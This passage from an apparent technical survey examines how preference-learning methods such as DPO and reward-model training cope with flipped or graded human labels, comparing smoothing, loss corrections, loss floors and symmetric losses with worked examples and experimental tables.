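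Huang and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated logistic regression, using the true p. Setting α = min(p, 1 − p) gave a lower average test loss than either no smoothing or the squared-error formula. They then trained two open language models, Zephyr-7B and StarChat2-15B, with DPO. For both models, GPT-4 and a reward model called ArmoRM each preferred the CALS responses to those from ordinary DPO more often than the reverse. On Zephyr-7B, CALS also beat DPO with uniform smoothing weights of 0.1 and 0.2. These 2024 results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about robustness to wrong labels because the team did not add label flips.

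### Iterative data smoothing

In CALS the target always favours the recorded label, whereas *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) lets the model's predictions override it. After each epoch, the method replaces each target with a weighted average of its old value and the model's current prediction, which had a weight of 0.7 in the paper's language-model experiments. If a pair's only label is flipped and the model gives the marked response a 10% chance of being preferred, the target drops from 1 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. Training on the pair still pushes the marked response's reward up, but only until its predicted chance reaches 37%, so the wrong label no longer pushes the model to reverse the correct order. The method also weakens labels in this way when they record an honest minority preference.

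The motivating example has three responses, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first response with the second, and one of the first with the third. That single label has a 27% chance of favouring the third response. If it does, minimizing the plain loss sends the third response's reward to infinity, and a policy that maximizes reward chooses it. Under iterative data smoothing, the rewards of often-compared pairs settle before their targets move much, while the targets of rarely compared pairs drift to one half before their rewards move much.

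The guarantee depends on stopping at the right time. For a pair with N comparisons, let s be the observed share of votes for A, a the learning rate, b the speed at which targets move, and T the training time. If bT is small and aNT is large, the predicted probability differs from s by at most

max(2(1 − exp(−bT)), exp(−s(1 − s)aNT)).

Zhu and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited training, the method eventually gives all responses equal rewards. They tried a variant whose stationary points include the true rewards, but it performed worse in practice. The guarantee also applies to s, which still includes the effect of flips.

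For their main experiment, the team used prompts and responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data but drew new labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They then trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. The models trained with the plain loss began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the test loss of those trained with iterative data smoothing kept falling. A small policy trained against the plain-loss reward model began to lose true reward after a few thousand steps, while one trained against the reward model that used iterative data smoothing kept improving. The team had selected the best checkpoint for each method, so early stopping alone did not eliminate the difference.

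The simulated labels contained graded preference but no flips. The method also has no effect in the first epoch, because the targets start as the recorded labels. Developers who train reward models for one epoch, as is most common, would get no benefit unless they updated the targets more often.

### Geometric averaging

A target margin may not be what a policy needs, even when the probability behind it is accurate. Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, use an estimated preference p̂ to decide how strongly a pair should affect training, without trying to match it. In the DPO loss, they replace the policy's probability for each response with a weighted geometric average of its probabilities for both. The preferred response gets weight p̂ in one average and 1 − p̂ in the other, so the margin is multiplied by p̂ − (1 − p̂),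 and the loss becomes

log(1 + exp(−(2p̂ − 1)Δ)).

A tie with p̂ = 0.5 has no effect. For any other pair, the loss keeps pushing the rewards apart, with no finite target margin. The table gives the strength of that push, and negative numbers mean the loss pulls the rewards back together.

| Estimate p̂ | Current margin | Plain loss | Soft target p̂ | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
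| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 4.60 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 | 2.20 | 0.10 | −0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.55 | 4.60 | 0.01 | −0.44 | 0.04 |

Soft targets and geometric averaging start out identical but diverge as margins grow. They differ most on near ties, where a soft target strongly pushes the model to give equal rewards to two responses that may both be good.

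Furuta and colleagues argue that matching probabilities can hurt generation. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, the training data had a peak among low-reward actions. The soft-target loss recovered the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy still put its highest probability on that peak. A language model with the same problem would produce a poor output if it always picked the most probable one. The plain loss and geometric averaging moved the policy to better actions. The difference is partly due to scale, because the toy policy multiplies the data distribution by exp(r), and dividing the accurate rewards by a small enough KL coefficient would also have moved the policy off the peak.

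Their language-model experiments show the same split between prediction and generation. On a dataset of everyday plans, DPO with soft targets was the most accurate on average at predicting which of two responses the judge preferred, including pairs written by models absent from training. But the plans it generated beat GPT-4's only 36% of the time, compared with 66% for plain DPO and 72% for geometric averaging. The gaps were smaller on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, where the win rates were 16.1%, 16.2% and 19.8%, respectively. The PaLM 2 model that supplied the training preferences also judged these comparisons. This gave all three methods the same advantage, but the win rates measure agreement with one judge.

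The researchers also had to generate closer pairs, because the judge's probabilities on popular preference datasets were mostly between 0.95 and 1, where soft targets add little. They used a larger KL coefficient to offset the smaller gradients. On the planning data, the best coefficient was 0.3 for geometric averaging and 0.1 for plain DPO.

### When the target itself is wrong

Random flips partly cancel when a network averages over similar pairs, but a judge's mistakes may not. If a judge gives 80% to the worse response whenever that response is longer, each such pair has a target margin of 1.39 in the wrong direction, and more data reinforces the error. A model that sets its own targets has the same problem, because when it misjudges a pair, the target moves toward its mistake.

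Most of the safeguards reduce the damage from errors without finding them. Clamping shrinks a wrong margin but doesn't change its sign. Bai and colleagues used 16 differently worded principles, which made the reward model more robust, but this helps only with errors that depend on the wording. Zhu and colleagues returned to the best checkpoint on held-out data after each epoch, because a bad round of target updates could make the model worse. How well this works depends on the accuracy of the held-out labels.

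Another option is to give uncertain pairs less weight. When Furuta and colleagues used a policy's own preferences as training labels, geometric averaging clearly improved results, while converting the same preferences to hard labels made DPO worse. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) likewise weights pairs by a small model's confidence when training a larger one. Neither approach protects against a judge that is confidently wrong.

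Human labels can reveal such errors. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes work that combines many biased AI labels with a few careful human ones, with guarantees for recovering human preferences. Simply pooling the two kinds of label may not be enough, since Lee and colleagues combined human and AI feedback and saw no improvement over human feedback alone.

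## Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Smoothed labels, vote shares and judge probabilities all leave the effect of flips in the training target. A developer who knows the flip rate can remove it, because the formula for the noisy preference probability inverts to

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

In the running example, (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 recovers the clean preference of 0.9. This arithmetic would be enough with hundreds of labels per pair, but most pairs have only one, so the loss itself has to be corrected. The backward correction reweights the loss on each recorded label. The forward correction passes the model's prediction through the flip process and compares the result with the label. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues named both methods in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) and tested them on image and text classifiers.

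### The backward correction

Write ℓ(Δ) for the plain loss. The aim is a corrected loss ℓ_B whose average over random flips equals ℓ. Suppose the honest label favours A, and Δ is A's reward minus B's. The recorded label also favours A with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε it favours B, and the margin of the recorded label is then −Δ. The corrected loss must therefore satisfy

(1 − ε) ℓ_B(Δ) + ε ℓ_B(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ).

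An honest label for B gives the same condition with the signs swapped:

(1 − ε) ℓ_B(−Δ) + ε ℓ_B(Δ) = ℓ(−Δ).

These are two linear equations in two unknowns. Multiplying the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

ℓ_B(Δ) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(Δ) − ε ℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

Since ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ, this simplifies to

ℓ_B(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ)) − εΔ / (1 − 2ε).

The correction is thus the plain loss plus a constant bonus for each unit of margin, which is one third when ε = 0.2.

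Natarajan and colleagues published this correction for binary classification in 2013, and Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to preference learning. The corrected loss is called robust DPO (rDPO) when Δ is a difference in implicit reward, and the robust reward model loss (rRM) when Δ comes from a separate reward model. The derivation doesn't require ℓ to be logistic, so the same correction works for the squared loss of IPO or the hinge loss of SLiC. It also extends to full rankings, but the corrected loss then needs a term for every possible order, or 24 terms for four responses.

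In the running example, at a margin of 2.20, each of the 74 labels for A pushes the margin up with a force of 0.43, and each of the 26 labels for B pushes it down with a force of 1.23. The two totals balance, so the average loss has its minimum at the clean margin. Each label, flipped or not, pushes 0.33 harder than it would under the plain loss. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that robust DPO moves further in the wrong direction on a flipped pair than plain DPO. The correction works because labels for A outnumber labels for B, so adding the same force to every label favors A.

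### Label smoothing with a negative weight

Label smoothing adds αΔ to the plain loss, so the backward correction is label smoothing with α = −ε/(1 − 2ε). Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved this equivalence in *To Smooth or Not?* for classifiers whose labels flip at the same rate in both directions. They call the method negative label smoothing. In the running example, α is −1/3, so the target is 4/3 for the marked response and −1/3 for the other. Probabilities cannot reach these targets, and only opposing labels on the same or similar pairs keep the margin finite.

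Their analysis also puts smoothing and correction on one scale. Suppose a model trained on clean labels does best with some positive smoothing weight α*, because a little smoothing reduces overfitting. Flips already smooth the labels, so the best weight on noisy labels is

α = (α* − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

If the best smoothing weight for clean labels, α*, is 0.1, the best weight for noisy labels is 0.06 at a flip rate of 0.05, zero at 0.1 and −0.17 at 0.2. A developer should therefore smooth when the flip rate is below α* and correct the loss when it is above α*. However, α* can't be measured without clean labels.

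The paper's experiments on small classification datasets follow this pattern. On the Splice dataset with clean labels, a smoothing weight of 0.4 gave 98.0% accuracy and a weight of −4 gave 94.3%. With 40% of the labels flipped, the order reversed: 0.4 gave 76.0%, no smoothing gave 80.6% and −4 gave 84.5%. The exact correction at that flip rate is −2, which gave 83.0%, so overcorrecting did not reduce accuracy there. However, accuracy depends only on which class the model ranks first and does not measure whether its probabilities are right.

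### The cost in data

Removing the bias makes the estimate noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in robust DPO's parameters is at most of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. Since the error falls with the square root of n, matching the bound for clean data takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. The proof covers policies that are log-linear in fixed features, and it requires the reference model's responses to cover those features well. For neural networks, the general version of the bound has an extra term that does not vanish as data grow.

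The bound does not show a second drawback, which appears when we estimate p from many labels of one pair. If a share s of the recorded labels favours A, the corrected estimate of p is (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε), and its variance per label is q(1 − q)/(1 − 2ε)². With clean labels the variance would be p(1 − p). Dividing by 1 − 2ε increases the variance, and q(1 − q) is also larger than p(1 − p), because flips bring a lopsided vote closer to even. The last column gives the ratio of the two variances for a pair with p = 0.9.

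| Flip rate ε | Equivalent smoothing weight | Increase in error bound | Labels needed according to the bound | Labels needed for a pair with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.125 | 1.25 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.2 | −0.33 | 1.67 times | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 0.4 | −2 | 5 times | 25 times | 68 times |

At flip rates up to 0.2, a large preference dataset can probably compensate for the extra variance. At 0.4, a dataset of 100,000 pairs is at most as informative as 4,000 clean ones, and checking some labels by hand may be a better use of effort. The plain loss avoids the extra variance, but more data will not move its estimate from 1.05 to the true value of 2.20.

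### A loss with no floor

The plain loss is never negative, but the backward correction subtracts a multiple of the margin Δ from it, so the corrected loss falls without limit as the margin grows. For a pair with a single label, the plain loss also favors a larger margin, though with a gradient that shrinks toward zero. Under the backward correction with ε = 0.2, the gradient's magnitude is still 0.34 at a margin of 4.60 and never drops below 0.33. A network flexible enough to fit each pair separately can therefore keep lowering its training loss by raising the margin in favor of every recorded label, whether or not the label is right.

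Collecting more labels per pair reduces the problem only slowly. The corrected loss has a finite best margin only if the share of votes for A lies strictly between ε and 1 − ε. With five labels on a pair like the running example, the votes split four to one or five to zero 63% of the time, and the best margin is then infinite. Even with 100 labels, the best margin is infinite roughly 10% of the time.

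Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the parameters and the network's outputs are bounded, which also bounds the variance of the loss. That variance is ε(1 − ε)Δ²/(1 − 2ε)², so it grows with the square of the margin. Patrini and colleagues note that the corrected loss can be negative and that inverting the flip process can be numerically unstable. They suggest mixing the assumed flip process with one that has no flips before inverting it, which for preferences means assuming a lower flip rate. In the running example, an equal mix lowers the assumed rate from 0.2 to 0.1 and gives a margin of 1.39.

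If the average corrected loss is well below zero on a large training set, the model has fitted the flips or the assumed flip rate is too high. For any fixed model, the expected corrected loss at the right rate equals the expected plain loss on clean labels, which cannot be negative. Wei and colleagues report an example of the second problem on a dataset called Waveform, where the average training loss on clean labels was 0.18. After flips at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, correcting for the true rate gave average losses of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.19. Correcting for 0.3 when the true rate was 0.1 drove the average loss to about −61,893.

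On larger image datasets, Wei and colleagues often had to train with the plain loss first and then switch to the negative weight. Networks tend to learn the easy, correctly labelled examples first, so making them more confident later mostly reinforces correct patterns.

The missing floor is partly a property of the logistic loss. When the same recipe corrects the squared loss of IPO, the result is, up to a constant,

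(Δ − 1/(2(1 − 2ε)))².

The correction changes only the target margin, which rises from 0.50 to 0.83 when the flip rate ε is 0.2. The loss still has a minimum, even for a pair with one label. With many labels, the fitted margin is p − ½, the same as on clean data.

### Pairs with few labels

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) explains why the guarantee of unbiasedness means little for a network that memorizes its labels. The proof holds the model's prediction fixed and averages over possible flips. Once a network has memorized its labels, its prediction depends on which of them flipped, so the averaging step no longer applies. Liu calls this the memorization paradox.

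Liu then studies how the methods treat an example depending on how often it occurs in the training data, counting near-duplicates as repeats. The analysis assumes that each example has one true label and that the network reproduces whatever label distribution the loss implies for each example. Under these assumptions, backward correction amounts to replacing the observed vote shares with corrected ones and clipping the results to between 0 and 1.

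When an example has three labels, one of them wrong, and the flip rate is 0.2, plain training gives the wrong answer a probability of 33%. Smoothing with α = 0.2 raises this to 40%, and correction lowers it to 22%. If two of the labels are wrong, the probability is 67% with plain training, 60% with smoothing and 78% with correction. So correction raises the probability of the majority label, and smoothing lowers it. Liu proves more generally that smoothing beats correction exactly when most of an example's labels are wrong. At this flip rate, the chance of a wrong majority is 20% with one label, 10% with three and 6% with five, and it shrinks exponentially as more are added.

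Liu recommends smoothing as the safer choice for rare examples, but whether it is better depends on how errors are measured. When an example has a single label, the corrected model reproduces that label and is wrong 20% of the time. Smoothing with α = 0.2 gives the wrong answer a probability of 80% if the label was flipped and 20% otherwise, which averages to 32%. Correction is therefore better by Liu's own measure, the expected probability of a wrong answer. Smoothing is better under the plain loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Its average loss on the true label is 0.50, while the corrected model's loss is infinite whenever the label is flipped. The plain loss seems more relevant for a reward model, because a huge margin in the wrong direction does more damage than a small one once a policy trains on it.

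### The forward correction

The forward correction leaves the label alone and changes the prediction. It applies the flip rate to the model's predicted probability before comparing it with the label, which gives the noisy-likelihood loss that conservative DPO bounds from above:

ℓ_F(Δ) = −log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)].

With enough labels, its minimum in the running example is at the clean margin of 2.20, as it is for the backward correction.

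Christiano and colleagues already used this loss in 2017, with ε = 0.05 to allow for random answers.

The forward loss always lies between −log(1 − ε) and −log ε. For ε = 0.2 the range is 0.22 to 1.61, and for Christiano and colleagues' rate it is 0.05 to 3.00. No single pair can cost more than the upper limit, however strongly the label contradicts the model. The slope with respect to the margin is

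−(1 − σ(Δ)) · (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) / [(1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) + ε].

The first factor is the gradient of the plain loss. If flips come from annotators answering at random with probability 2ε, which produces a flip rate of ε, the second factor is the probability, given the recorded label, that the annotator was not answering at random. The lower the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, the smaller this factor is and the more it reduces what the model learns from that label.

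As the margin falls from large positive values, the push towards the recorded label first grows, as under the plain loss. It peaks at Δ = ½ log(ε/(1 − ε)) and then fades to zero. The peak has a strength of 0.33 at a margin of −0.69 when ε = 0.2, and 0.63 at −1.47 when ε = 0.05. The table gives the push for a flip rate of 0.2.

| Margin of the recorded label | Plain loss | Backward correction | Forward correction |
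|---|---|---|---|
| −4.60 | 0.99 | 1.32 | 0.03 |
| −2.20 | 0.90 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| −0.69 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 4.60 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

The two corrections have the same best average margin, but a flipped label affects training much more under the backward correction. When the model has correctly learned that one response is far better, a flipped label produces a gradient of magnitude 1.32 under the backward correction and 0.03 under the forward correction. However, the forward loss also produces very little gradient from correct labels on pairs the model has badly wrong. If early training gives a pair a margin of −4.60, the correct label can hardly move it back.

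The forward correction has the weaker theoretical guarantee. Patrini and colleagues prove only that its minimizer is the same as for clean data, whereas the backward correction matches the clean loss on average at every margin. The forward correction nevertheless did better in their experiments, and they attribute this partly to the fact that it doesn't explicitly invert the flip process. Another likely reason is the difference in how the two corrections push on contradicting labels.

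### The Unbiased Reward Model loss

In Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, the forward correction reappears under a new name. They start from a reward model trained with the plain loss on noisy labels and ask how to convert its margin Δ_noisy into a clean one. With a = ε/(1 − ε), the answer is

Δ = log[(exp(Δ_noisy) − a) / (1 − a · exp(Δ_noisy))].

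For the running example, a = 0.25 and exp(1.05) is about 2.85, which gives log 9, or 2.20. A developer could apply this formula to the finished reward model only when comparing two responses. Reinforcement learning usually scores one response at a time, so the researchers build the conversion into training instead. They write the noisy margin in terms of the clean one, substitute it into the plain loss and drop a constant. The result is the Unbiased Reward Model (URM) loss:

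−log[(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)].

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(Δ) + 1 turns it into σ(Δ) + aσ(−Δ), which is the forward correction's probability divided by 1 − ε. The URM loss therefore equals ℓ_F(Δ) + log(1 − ε). The constant shifts the minimum to zero and does not affect training. The DPO version, UDPO, makes the same substitution with the implicit reward.

A higher assumed flip rate also slows training. The largest gradient of the corrected loss with respect to the reward difference is (1 − √a)/(1 + √a), where a is the flip rate divided by one minus the flip rate. This maximum falls from 0.50 at a flip rate of 0.1 to 0.10 at 0.4. A rescaled variant divides the loss by this maximum to keep the largest gradient at 1. Experiments that compare flip rates without rescaling the loss or retuning the learning rate mix the effect of the correction with the effect of smaller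 updates.

### Adding a floor to the training loss

The forward loss has a ceiling for each pair, but the model can still memorize flipped labels. The loss keeps falling as the margin in favor of the recorded label grows, so a pair whose only label is flipped can move towards an infinite margin in the wrong direction, though the gradient shrinks quickly.

The forward correction alone does not prevent overfitting, so Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, limit how far the training loss may fall. If 40% of binary labels flip at random and the clean labels are certain, even a perfect model that has not seen the labels has an average loss of 0.673, the entropy of a 60–40 coin. A model that memorizes the labels can reach 0 under the plain loss and 0.511 under the forward correction. A corrected training loss between 0.511 and 0.673 is therefore evidence of overfitting.

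Their remedy replaces the average loss L on each batch with |L − B|, where B is the floor. Training proceeds as usual while L is above B, but when L falls below B, the gradient changes sign and the model partly unlearns the batch. On the image dataset CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels changed, adding the floor raised accuracy from 75.1% to 82.2% for the forward correction and from 59.9% to 76.0% for the plain loss. The floor alone helped the plain loss about as much as the forward correction did. Across all datasets and losses tested, the floor improved results 82% of the time.

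Preference data would need a higher floor than the flip rate alone suggests. Toner and Storkey assume that clean labels are certain, so a flip rate of 0.2 gives a floor of 0.50. In the running example, the lowest loss a model can reach without memorizing labels is 0.57, because people disagree even without flips. With a floor of 0.50, the model could still memorize labels to push its loss below 0.57. Setting a higher floor requires an estimate of graded preference as well as of the flip rate. Toner and Storkey test only image classifiers and the forward correction. They leave the backward correction, which needs a floor more than the forward correction does, to later work.

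### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

Estimating ε from the labels themselves requires an extra assumption, which for Patrini and colleagues is that the true label of some examples is certain. For preferences, such a pair has p = 1 and q = 1 − ε, so we can estimate ε by subtracting the most confident prediction of a well-calibrated plain model from 1. If the clearest pair in the data has p = 0.99 instead, the estimate is 0.206 when the truth is 0.2, which is a harmless error. But a model that has memorized its labels will make some predictions close to 1, so the estimate will be close to 0 whatever the true flip rate. Patrini and colleagues found this estimate to be the bottleneck in their method.

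Held-out labels can also be used to estimate the flip rate, at least for the forward correction. On a single pair, p = 0.9 with ε = 0.2 predicts the same votes as p = 0.74 with ε = 0. Across pairs, the predictions differ because only the correct flip rate makes the margins consistent with a single reward for each response. The differences are small, so estimating the rate this way takes a lot of data. Comparing backward losses on held-out pairs does not work, because raising the assumed rate always lowers the loss when the average margin of the recorded labels is positive.

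Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that the flip rate need not be known precisely. They claim their loss still reaches the unbiased solution if the assumed rate is higher than the true one, and they advise setting it high enough to cover any plausible amount of noise. Their proof assumes that the clean preference probability is 1 for every pair. The correct margin is then infinite, and an assumed rate at or above the true one also produces an infinite margin. Their simulation, which draws labels for one pair with flip rates of 0.2 and 0.4, makes the same assumption.

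The claim fails when preferences are graded. Both corrections set σ(Δ) to (q − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂), where ε̂ is the assumed flip rate. For q = 0.74 and ε̂ = 0.3, this is 0.44/0.4 = 1.1. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the margin diverges. The same paper's proof that the loss ranks pairs correctly includes the condition that the best margin is finite only if the less popular response's share of the votes is greater than ε̂. The table gives the fitted margin for three pairs when the true flip rate is 0.2.

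| Assumed flip rate | Pair with p = 0.60 | Pair with p = 0.90 | Pair with p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain loss) | 0.24 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| 0.20 (correct) | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 3.89 | infinite |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | infinite | infinite |

Underestimating the flip rate leaves some of the shrinkage uncorrected, but the errors are moderate. Overestimating it by the same amount can remove the limit on the margin, starting with the clearest pairs. If the size of the reward matters, someone unsure whether ε is 0.1 or 0.3 should therefore lean towards 0.1.

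Two facts support the claim. The diverging margins have the right sign, so an overestimate does not reverse the order of a pair with many labels, and a test that uses only the order may show no harm. Under the forward loss, the margins also grow more and more slowly, because the push shrinks towards zero at large margins. With an assumed rate of 0.3, the backward correction instead keeps a constant average push of 0.1 on the pair with p = 0.9, so that pair's margin grows without slowing.

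### A flip rate for each pair

A single flip rate can be correct on average but wrong for almost every pair. Suppose half the pairs have a flip rate of 0.05 and half a rate of 0.35, and a developer corrects all of them using the average of 0.2. For pairs with p = 0.9 and reliable labels, q is 0.86 and the correction is too strong. The implied probability is 1.1, so the margins diverge. For pairs with the same p and unreliable labels, q is 0.62 and the correction is too weak, giving a margin of 0.85 when the correct margin is 2.20.

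*When Human Preferences Flip* replaces ε in the forward correction with a separate estimate for each pair. Its method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), predicts the flip rate by logistic regression from three kinds of feature: the lengths of the responses, how probable they are under the policy, and their implicit rewards. For each kind, the regression uses the average over the two responses and their absolute difference, so the prediction does not depend on which response is labelled as preferred. After a warm-up phase that trains the regression, training alternates between updating it and updating the policy.

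If the estimated rate for a pair is 0.5, the slope is zero and the pair has no effect. Above 0.5, the slope changes sign and training moves towards the response labelled worse. The method can therefore correct wrong labels that a uniform correction could only reweight, but it can also reverse the labels of annotators who sincerely disagree with the majority.

Flips are hard to distinguish from graded preference. A vote share of 0.74 fits p = 0.9 with a flip rate of 0.2, p = 0.8 with a flip rate of 0.1, or p = 0.74 with no flips. If every pair had its own free flip rate, these cases could not be distinguished from the data, so separating them depends on the small set of features used to estimate the rate. Some of these features, such as the difference in implicit reward, also measure how close the comparison is. The paper proves that the flip model converges quickly, but only if the policy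 already predicts the clean preferences correctly, which is what the method is supposed to achieve.

In the paper's experiments, a randomly initialized logistic model scored each pair on the same kinds of feature, and the team reversed the label of every pair that scored above a threshold. This makes flips almost a fixed function of the pair, so averaging over similar pairs cannot cancel them. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on the preference dataset UltraFeedback and measured how often its implicit reward agreed with unflipped test labels.

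| Share of labels flipped by the rule | Plain DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Robust DPO helps when flips are fairly rare, but at a 40% flip rate it does worse than no correction and worse than guessing. A uniform correction reinforces the majority label among similar pairs, and under this rule whole groups of similar pairs have the wrong label.

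FA-DPO's accuracy rises slightly as the share of flips grows, which suggests that it learned the rule. The team gave its flip model only the length features in these runs to imitate a mismatch with reality, but the flips still came from the same family of models as the estimator. Human errors may be much harder to predict from length and probability. The method is also sensitive to whether training includes a warm-up phase. With 20% of labels flipped on a second dataset, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it.

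## Symmetric and bounded losses

Symmetric losses don't need an estimate of the flip rate, unlike the forward and backward corrections, where an overestimate can make the margins of the clearest pairs grow without bound. If flips are uniform and the flip rate is below one half, the model that minimizes a symmetric loss on clean labels also minimizes it on noisy labels.

### The symmetric condition

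A loss ℓ is symmetric if its values at opposite margins always add up to the same constant K:

ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) = K.

The plain loss fails this test, since the sum is 1.39 at a margin of zero and 4.62 at a margin of 4.60.

Suppose an honest label has margin Δ. A flip, which happens with probability ε, changes the margin of the recorded label to −Δ, so the expected loss is (1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) + εℓ(−Δ). Substituting K − ℓ(Δ) for ℓ(−Δ) gives

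(1 − 2ε) ℓ(Δ) + εK.

The same holds for the risk, which is the average loss over all pairs. The noisy risk is (1 − 2ε) times the clean risk, plus a constant. The model with the lower risk on clean labels, out of any two, therefore also has the lower risk on noisy labels, even if the models are too small to fit every pair.

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson proved this for classifiers in 2015. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, extend it to reward models and to DPO, calling the DPO method symmetric preference optimization (SymPO). Their proof shows that applying the backward correction to a symmetric loss returns the same loss up to a scale factor and a constant, so the loss is already corrected for every flip rate.

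Three symmetric losses are common:

| Loss | Formula | Slope | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(Δ)) | −σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) | 1 |
| Ramp | ½ − Δ/2, clipped to between 0 and 1 | −½ for margins between −1 and 1, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Unhinged | 1 − Δ | −1 | 2 |

The sigmoid and ramp losses are also bounded, with a maximum of 1 per pair, but they are not convex, so training can get stuck on their flat parts. A convex symmetric loss has to be a straight line, like the unhinged loss.

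Differentiating the symmetric condition shows that the loss has the same slope at Δ and −Δ. On any given pair, a label for A and a label for B therefore produce gradients of equal size and opposite sign. At a margin of 2.20, the sigmoid loss gives a gradient of size 0.09 for either label, while the plain loss gives 0.1 for the label that agrees with the model's ranking and 0.9 for the label that disagrees.

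### Order without probability

When opposing labels pull equally hard, the majority always wins. In the running example, with 74 labels for A and 26 for B, the average sigmoid loss is

0.74 − 0.48σ(Δ),

which keeps falling towards 0.26 as the margin grows. The best margin is infinite, as it would be for any pair with p above 0.5. The loss thus keeps the order of the two responses but discards the strength of the preference. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove the same result: under the sigmoid loss, the best model gives every pair a probability of 0 or 1. The ramp loss is no more informative, because every margin of 1 or more is equally good.

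In practice, margins stay finite because the loss gradient shrinks as the margin grows. At a margin of 4.60, the sigmoid loss has a gradient of only 0.01 in magnitude with respect to the margin. A network's final margins therefore depend on how long it trained and how many similar pairs it saw, as well as on how strongly people prefer one response.

### When the right order is enough

Nishimori and colleagues argue that a policy can improve without accurate margins. They call a reward rank-preserving if it ranks all responses in the same order as the true reward. They prove that the best policy for such a reward earns more true reward on average than the reference model, assuming that the reference model gives every response some probability and that the responses are not all equally good.

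Let w be the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference model. The average of w under the reference model is 1, so the gain in true reward equals the covariance between w and the true reward. Since the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), w rises with the learned reward r, which rises with the true reward. The covariance is therefore positive.

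However, a policy can beat the reference model and still do much worse than one trained on the true rewards. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 3, 0 and −0.1, and the reference model picks each a third of the time, for an average of 0.97. With β = 1, training on the true rewards raises the average to 2.74. Learned rewards of 0.1, 0 and −3 rank the responses correctly, but training on them raises the average only to 1.54, because the policy mostly learns to avoid the third response. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, as the paper acknowledges.

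The theorem covers every classification-calibrated loss, meaning one whose minimum has the right sign for every pair. The plain loss is one of these, so the theorem also gives no reason to prefer symmetric losses over it. Uniform flips leave q on the same side of one half as p, so the plain loss still gets the sign right on noisy labels if the model can fit each pair separately.

The plain and symmetric losses differ when each response must have a single reward. Suppose A truly beats C by 4.60, while B beats D and D beats C by 2.20 each, so A is slightly better than B. At a flip rate of 0.2, the plain loss puts A above C by 1.35 but B above C by 2.10, so it ranks B above A unless the data contain many direct comparisons of A and B. In theory, a symmetric loss gets the order right with even a small share of direct comparisons. With none, it can't order A and B, whereas the plain loss on clean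 labels could by adding up margins.

### The MNIST experiment

Nishimori and colleagues tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST image dataset. The true reward of an image was its digit. They sampled the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so about 9% of the labels favoured the smaller digit before any were flipped. They trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs and measured how often it gave the larger digit the higher reward on 1,000 test pairs. The table gives averages over five runs.

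| Share of labels flipped | Plain (logistic) | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 92.2% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 68.8% |

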